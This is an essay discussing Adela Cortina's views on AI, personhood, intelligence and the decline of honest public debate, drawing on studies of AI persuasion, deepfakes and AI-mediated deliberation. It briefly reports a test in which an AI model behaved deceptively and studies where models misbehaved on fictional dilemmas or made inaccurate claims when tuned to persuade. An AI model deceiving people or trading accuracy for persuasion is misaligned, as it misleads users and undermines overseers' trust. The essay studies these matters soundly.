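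Cortina accuses Coeckelbergh and Gunkel of inconsistency, since they write at one point that machines "seem" to possess *logos* and elsewhere that the models talk to us. If the models really did talk, she says, that should affect how morality and the law treat them. She adds that the line between persons and things had already blurred, because some Latin American constitutions recognise the rights of nature. This makes Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's idea less new but more plausible. If a river can have rights without being a person, a status between person and thing is at least possible, and Cortina would need to explain why a language model shouldn't have it.

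Her own theory raises a similar difficulty, because Cortina holds that we become persons by recognising one another. Many people already treat chatbots as friends, and someone could ask why their recognition doesn't count. Cortina has to answer that recognition must be mutual. In the 2026 paper she writes that there is not enough basis for saying that language models are conscious, have intentions or can reciprocate. This claim is more cautious and easier to defend than her 2025 statement that AI systems "cannot be persons".

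Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, thinks refusing rights to AI is discrimination. He proposes a declaration of rights for all intelligent and autonomous beings, and calls it speciesism to rank living things above AI because AI runs on silicon. If a machine were conscious and could set its own ends, its material would be a bad reason to deny it rights. Cortina can reply that today's machines lack these abilities, and that treating different things differently isn't discrimination. That reply works only if she doesn't make a biological body itself the test for having rights.

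### From special intelligence to no intelligence

Cortina does make intelligence a test of moral agency. In the 2026 paper, she says that AI is artificial but isn't intelligence, because intelligence needs a biological body to find its place in the world, understand it from within a culture and take a stand on it. In the book, she had described existing systems as special AI, intelligent for particular tasks. In October 2026 she told an audience in Cartagena that AI can't define which ends are worth pursuing "because it is not intelligent", as *Murcia.com* reported in *Adela Cortina, en la I Jornada de Ética en la Universidad* (2026).

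Cortina has changed what she means by "intelligence". In 2019 she defined it broadly as the ability to pursue goals, plan, foresee consequences and use tools, and she was willing to speak of intelligence in plants. By 2026 she thought it consisted less in solving problems than in deciding which problems are worth solving. Many AI systems are intelligent by the older definition but may not be by the newer one. Under the newer definition, though, saying that AI isn't intelligent mostly repeats her view that machines can't choose ends.

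For the newer view she relies on the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who describes AI as agency without intelligence. A chess program or a delivery robot acts on its surroundings, adapts and gets results without understanding anything. In *Esto no es inteligencia*, Floridi (2026) predicts that we will one day say "AI" as we say "horsepower", without taking the term literally, but he insists that this makes AI no less revolutionary. In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), he and J. W. Sanders argued that something without a mind could be a moral agent, and could be accountable without being responsible in the human sense. Cortina adopts his account of agency but says flatly that robots are not moral agents.

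The body condition needs its own argument. In 2019 Cortina drew on the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man in a room answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. She concluded that symbols have no meaning for a machine without a body, because we get common sense from bodily experience. But Searle had considered giving the program a robot body with cameras and limbs, and denied that this would help, because he thought understanding depends on what brains do. If any kind of body is enough, robots already have one, and if the body must be alive, Cortina needs to explain what life contributes. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom she cites, offers an explanation by arguing that consciousness probably depends on being alive. His claim is a hypothesis rather than a definition, so evidence could count against it.

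Other writers have used consciousness as the test while leaving open whether machines could have it. Aguilar Blanc (2023), in *El despertar de las máquinas*, treats consciousness as necessary for moral agency and considers today's systems too narrow to be conscious. He still thinks we need a way to reconcile the hypothetical rights of future machines with human rights. Cortina left the question less open in 2019, when she wrote that feeling requires a body.

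### What a machine's conduct can show

In chapter 1, Cortina remarks that nobody in history has heard of a disloyal or treacherous machine. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI model had behaved deceptively during one of its tests. If disloyalty means deceiving people, her remark is out of date. She seems to mean more, because in the same passage she asks whether a machine could have motives, feelings and self-awareness. If disloyalty requires these, the model's conduct doesn't refute her. But the good record of earlier machines didn't support her either, since nothing they did could have counted as disloyal.

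She also says the idea that we could educate machines in our moral values is, for now, "pure speculation". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now tries something like this. In January 2026 it published a constitution, which it uses in training, that explains to the models how they should act and why. In "Teaching Claude Why" (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero. Training them on cases like those in the test also improved their test scores, but not their results in separate audits.

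The experiments now show that moral training can change what a model does in situations it wasn't trained on, though the kind of training matters a good deal. They don't show whether the models hold any values of their own, or settle Cortina's older worry that machines that keep learning by themselves might drop the values we gave them.

In Kant's example, an honest shopkeeper charges everyone the same fair price, and his customers can't tell whether he does it from duty or because it is good for business. Kant thought that we can never be certain of the motive, even in our own case. Cortina therefore can't demand that a machine prove by its conduct that it acts from duty, because no human could pass that test. But she can say that we have evidence about people beyond their conduct, since a neighbour has the same kind of body and childhood as we do. A language model has learned from an enormous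 amount of human writing, so it would produce convincing words of remorse whether or not it felt any. This is a good reason to doubt what a chatbot tells us about its inner life, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot has none.

A system's conduct is much better evidence on practical questions, such as whether it deceives its users and which tasks are safe to give it. If a care robot misleads a patient, its makers need to correct it whether or not it meant to, and the patient's family will want an answer from the makers and the care home.

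## What is the eclipse of communicative reason, and what part does AI play in it?

Max Horkheimer published *Eclipse of Reason* two years after the Second World War. He had hoped people would live and think more freely after the defeat of National Socialism, but he saw them becoming less able to resist what he called a growing apparatus of mass manipulation. Madrid Pérez (2025), in *Los usos de la IA en contextos de expansión del autoritarismo*, finds arguments there that bear on AI. Horkheimer complained that calculable probability was replacing truth, which almost describes how a language model chooses its words. He also compared society to a machine that has got rid of its pilot and is racing blindly through space. Madrid Pérez is more cautious about that comparison, because AI doesn't yet set its own goals.

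Cortina says that the discovery of communicative reason ended the eclipse of reason that Horkheimer described, and that a new eclipse has now begun. She is comparing a change in theory with a change in practice. Philosophers described a kind of reason that Horkheimer had neglected, but that doesn't mean public debate became more honest as a result. She complains that people in public life now seldom argue in good faith.

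The word "eclipse" fits because communicative reason is hidden rather than destroyed. Jesús Conill Sancho (2023), in *Ética discursiva e inteligencia artificial*, agrees with Habermas that the original use of language is to reach agreement. Even liars depend on this use, since lies work only on listeners who expect honesty.

### Connecting is not communicating

According to Cortina, platforms and social networks let people talk across every border, so humanity could in principle decide its future together. But communication requires people to mean what they say, and a better connection doesn't make anyone more honest. People also have to decide so fast that they can't check whether a piece of news is reliable, a deepfake (a realistic fabricated video, image or recording) or something ChatGPT wrote. This helps speakers who only want to produce an effect, and their strategic speech comes to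 fill the public space. In *Misión del periodismo en la España de hoy*, Cortina (2025) adds that the platforms contribute to this because they are built to gain subscribers, not to find the truth.

Each step is plausible, but the word "eclipse" also implies that public debate used to be better. Pérez Zafrilla (2025), in *La opinión pública digital*, gives reasons to doubt that. Before the internet, a small number of journalists and broadcasters shaped public opinion, and an ordinary citizen could do little more than write a letter to the editor. Political theorists in the 1980s and 1990s worried about apathy, and many hoped the internet would become a digital agora where people argued with those who disagreed with them. Instead, he writes, people mostly talk to those who agree with them, and everyone speaks but nobody listens. On his account, the internet failed to produce the debate people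 had hoped for, rather than ruining one that had been going well.

### One video, four claims

Habermas's four claims (intelligibility, truth, veracity and rightness) are easiest to tell apart in an example. Suppose that three days before an election, a video appears in which a candidate for mayor says she will close the town's hospital. A rival campaign made it with AI.

The video is intelligible, which is why it works. Its claim to truth fails because she never said those words and has no such plan, and its claim to veracity fails because the campaign knows this. The campaign has also broken a norm against attributing to people things they never said, a norm it would certainly appeal to if its own candidate were the victim.

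A neighbour who believes the video and forwards it also spreads a falsehood, but he means what he says. He has made an error, which he can correct once someone shows him that the video is fake. Cortina attributes error to the understanding and lying to the will. In her view, the software makes none of the four claims, because it does not intend to communicate anything. The people who made and published the video must answer for all of them.

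### Freedom, lies and silence

A speaker can answer for a claim only if they could have spoken differently. This is probably why the short chapter on freedom comes just before the chapters on language. It opens with Oedipus, who fulfils a prophecy by trying to escape it, and ends with technological determinism, the belief that technology follows a fixed course to which society must adapt. In Chapter 1, Cortina asks whether we aren't giving up our freedom in everyday life when we adopt the answers of algorithms without reflection or criticism. She also says there that the world of AI is already irreversible. This sounds determinist, but it is compatible with her defence of freedom if people can still choose what to do with AI.

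In chapter 9, Cortina discusses "post-veracity", a term Montoya Camacho had already used in *The era of post-truth, post-veracity and charlatanism* (2019). Cortina uses it to mean a time when people lie without guilt or fear because lying no longer loses them votes or money. Machiavelli advised rulers to appear virtuous, but Cortina thinks modern liars don't even need to do that. In chapter 1 she mentions a rare exception, the broadcaster Fox, which paid the voting-machine company Dominion more than $780 million over false claims about the 2020 US election.

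Cortina doesn't always keep to her own distinction between lies and errors. In the 2025 essay, she says people lie with impunity, and one of her examples is the claim that private companies were responsible for the April 2025 blackout in Spain and part of Portugal. That June, the Spanish government's inquiry blamed both the grid operator's planning and power plants that had failed to control the voltage as they should. Someone who blamed the companies may have been partly right. Even if they were wrong, showing that they lied would require evidence about what they believed.

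Speakers can also damage communication without saying anything false. According to Martínez-Villa, Cortina objects to words such as "democracy" and "progress" when people use them for their pleasant associations and give them no definite meaning. If a minister calls a tax "progressive" but won't say who would pay it, listeners have no definite claim to check.

Chapter 9 also has a section on critical social justice theory, a family of approaches that look for the ways language and accepted knowledge keep some groups in power over others. This topic has little to do with AI. Cortina objects in her 2026 paper that such "philosophies of suspicion" treat speech as an instrument of power, and she borrows Conill's word "logophobia" for the result. If every argument were only a move in a struggle for power, nobody could persuade anyone by giving a good reason. This argument is a sound reply to the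 most extreme version of the theory. But Cortina is suspicious too when she asks who profits from the promises about AI, and discourse ethics fully supports the complaint that a rule was made without hearing those it affects.

The problem in chapter 10 is that people stay silent. In *La espiral del silencio*, Noelle-Neumann saw public opinion partly as a form of social control that holds a community together. Cortina contrasts this with the ideal of public opinion as citizens exchanging arguments, which she prefers to call the public use of reason. She thinks social control is stronger because it affects everybody, not only an educated minority. Social control depends on which side can threaten the other with isolation. One way to make that threat is "moralistic aggression", in which people shame whoever made an argument instead of answering it.

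In the 2025 essay, Cortina argues that journalists add to the pressure when they call someone "far right" or "ultra-left" before reporting what that person said. She compares this to marking the cards. The comparison is too sweeping, since "far right" can be an accurate description that readers need, and omitting it can also mislead them. Her criticism is fairer when the label replaces the report, which she says also happens.

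### The right to understand, and to think for oneself

Cortina had championed clear language long before the book. In May 2017 she opened a seminar on language and journalism in San Millán, in northern Spain, with a lecture titled "Clear language: from the philosopher's courtesy to the citizens' right" (Carretero, 2017, *Crónica del seminario “Lenguaje claro, reto de la sociedad del siglo XXI”*). The title refers to the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who called clarity the philosopher's courtesy. Cortina turned it into a right with two parts. People are entitled to understand whatever affects them, so that they can respond to it themselves, and to have a named, responsible person take their response seriously.

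The speakers in San Millán were thinking of court rulings, tax demands and medical leaflets. A language model can now put a tax demand into plain Spanish in seconds. As long as that version is accurate, AI can help with the first part of the right, but it can't provide the second. If another program reads the taxpayer's reply, the taxpayer may understand the demand fully and still find nobody to answer for the decision.

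The book's last chapter is about education. Cortina told Pascual that justice is the central issue in education, because many people have no access to AI tools and inequality keeps growing. She also worries about autonomy. Kant wanted people to walk without the frames that support small children, but she thinks platforms that compete for our time and data are making people more dependent and making teaching more superficial. According to Martínez-Villa, she accepts that nobody can know exactly what today's children will need, but says we can know which moral values we want to pass on, for them to accept or discard.

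Her two concerns conflict, since wider access to a tool that makes pupils dependent would spread the dependence. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested something close to this in "Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning" (2025), with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than pupils without one, but scored 17% worse when they then took an exam on their own. A version that gave hints designed by teachers improved practice even more and largely avoided the harm in the exam. So the design of the tool matters as well as access to it, and pupils who have only the ordinary chatbot may most need a teacher.

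### How much of this is due to AI?

By Cortina's own account, AI plays a smaller part than the title suggests. In chapter 1 she writes that the greatest danger comes from people who deceive systematically, not from robots and algorithms distorting mutual understanding, because for now these are only products of our intellect. She then asks, "And tomorrow?" A year before ChatGPT appeared, Cortina (2021) had already described toxic polarisation, spread through social networks and the media, as an obstacle to democracy. Madrid Pérez similarly notes that fascism, Nazism, Stalinism and Francoism all grew without computers, but he still expects AI to play an essential part in spreading authoritarianism if nobody acts.

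AI was part of the platforms before chatbots, in the learning algorithms that choose which posts people see. The evidence about their effect is mixed. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023), in "How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?", studied more than 40,000 Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 US election. For three months, some of them saw posts in chronological order rather than the order chosen by the usual algorithm. They spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't become measurably less polarised. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in "Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization", moved hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users of X. This had a small but quick effect, changing feelings towards the opposing party by about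 two points on a scale of 100 after ten days.

Chatbots can argue with each person individually, which feeds couldn't do. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied this in "The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI". In three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain gave their views on political issues, and most of them then talked to one of 19 language models that tried to change their minds. The experiments covered 707 issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

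Tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions by up to 27%. The most successful instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since telling a model to invent facts made it no more convincing.

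This is the best evidence for a specifically AI-driven eclipse, though it doesn't quite fit Cortina's description. She expects demagogues to win by stirring up emotion, whereas these models persuaded people by producing apparent reasons faster than anyone could check them. Her distinction between lying and error also becomes harder to apply. On her view the model cannot lie, and a campaign that used it might not know which claims were false. The campaign would not care whether they were true, an attitude that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished from lying in *On Bullshit*. However, the participants were volunteers who had agreed to talk politics with a chatbot, and a real campaign would struggle to get voters to do that.

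Other researchers have used the same abilities for better ends. Madrid Pérez cites "Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI" (2024), in which Thomas Costello and colleagues had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss them with a chatbot. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 99.2% of them true.

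Researchers at Google DeepMind went further and named a system after Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described the "Habermas Machine" in *Science* in October 2024, the month Cortina's book came out. People in small groups wrote down their opinions on a divisive question in British politics. The system drafted statements that the whole group might accept, the members criticised the top-ranked one, and the system revised it. Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The groups were also less divided afterwards. The human mediators were other participants, not professionals, which made them fairly easy to outperform.

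The name is an overstatement, because the members wrote to the machine and never had to answer one another. The relation of subject to subject that Cortina cares about was mostly missing. The system also chose its drafts by predicting which ones people would approve of, as a politician does when picking empty words. But independent readers rated its statements as clearer and more informative than the human ones, so it didn't win approval by being vague. Cortina could regard it as a useful instrument as long as people supply the opinions and the criticism and decide whether to accept the result.

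People have already used AI to deceive voters outside experiments. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of people received a phone call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls, and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone calls in the US, fined him $6 million.

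The case supports Cortina's worry about veracity, since listeners can't judge a message properly without knowing that someone fabricated the voice. It doesn't show how many listeners believed the call or stayed at home because of it. AI makes such a call cheap to produce, but a person still has to decide to use it to deceive.

### Who decides where technology should go?

Cortina wants the people affected by technology to decide its direction, through a deliberation led by the United Nations. She points out that nobody who proposes this plans to include AI systems as participants. Aristotle said that people have speech so that they can discuss what is just and unjust, and she thinks this discussion is still a human task.

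The plan is hard to carry out, partly for reasons Cortina gives herself. A section of chapter 9 is titled "Dictators like to look democratic", and many governments in the United Nations fit that description. They could send delegates who repeat the official line and present them as citizens. Deliberation is also slow, and Cortina complains that technology leaves no time to think.

There have been small attempts. In 2021 the Global Assembly brought together 100 people, chosen by lottery from around the world, to discuss the climate crisis before the Glasgow summit, but governments did not have to follow their advice. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue is mainly for governments, though companies and other organisations take part, so it is still far from what Cortina has in mind.

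The political scientist James Fishkin has argued that mass participation, political equality and careful deliberation are very difficult to achieve together. A hundred people chosen by lottery can deliberate as equals, but everyone else is left out. "Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?", a later essay by Tessler and several colleagues, considers whether systems like theirs could ease this problem by handling far more contributions than a human chair could. If they could, Cortina's plan might need AI to work in practice. Whoever built the mediator would then have influence over the outcome, and today that would probably be one of the companies whose power the deliberation is supposed to limit.
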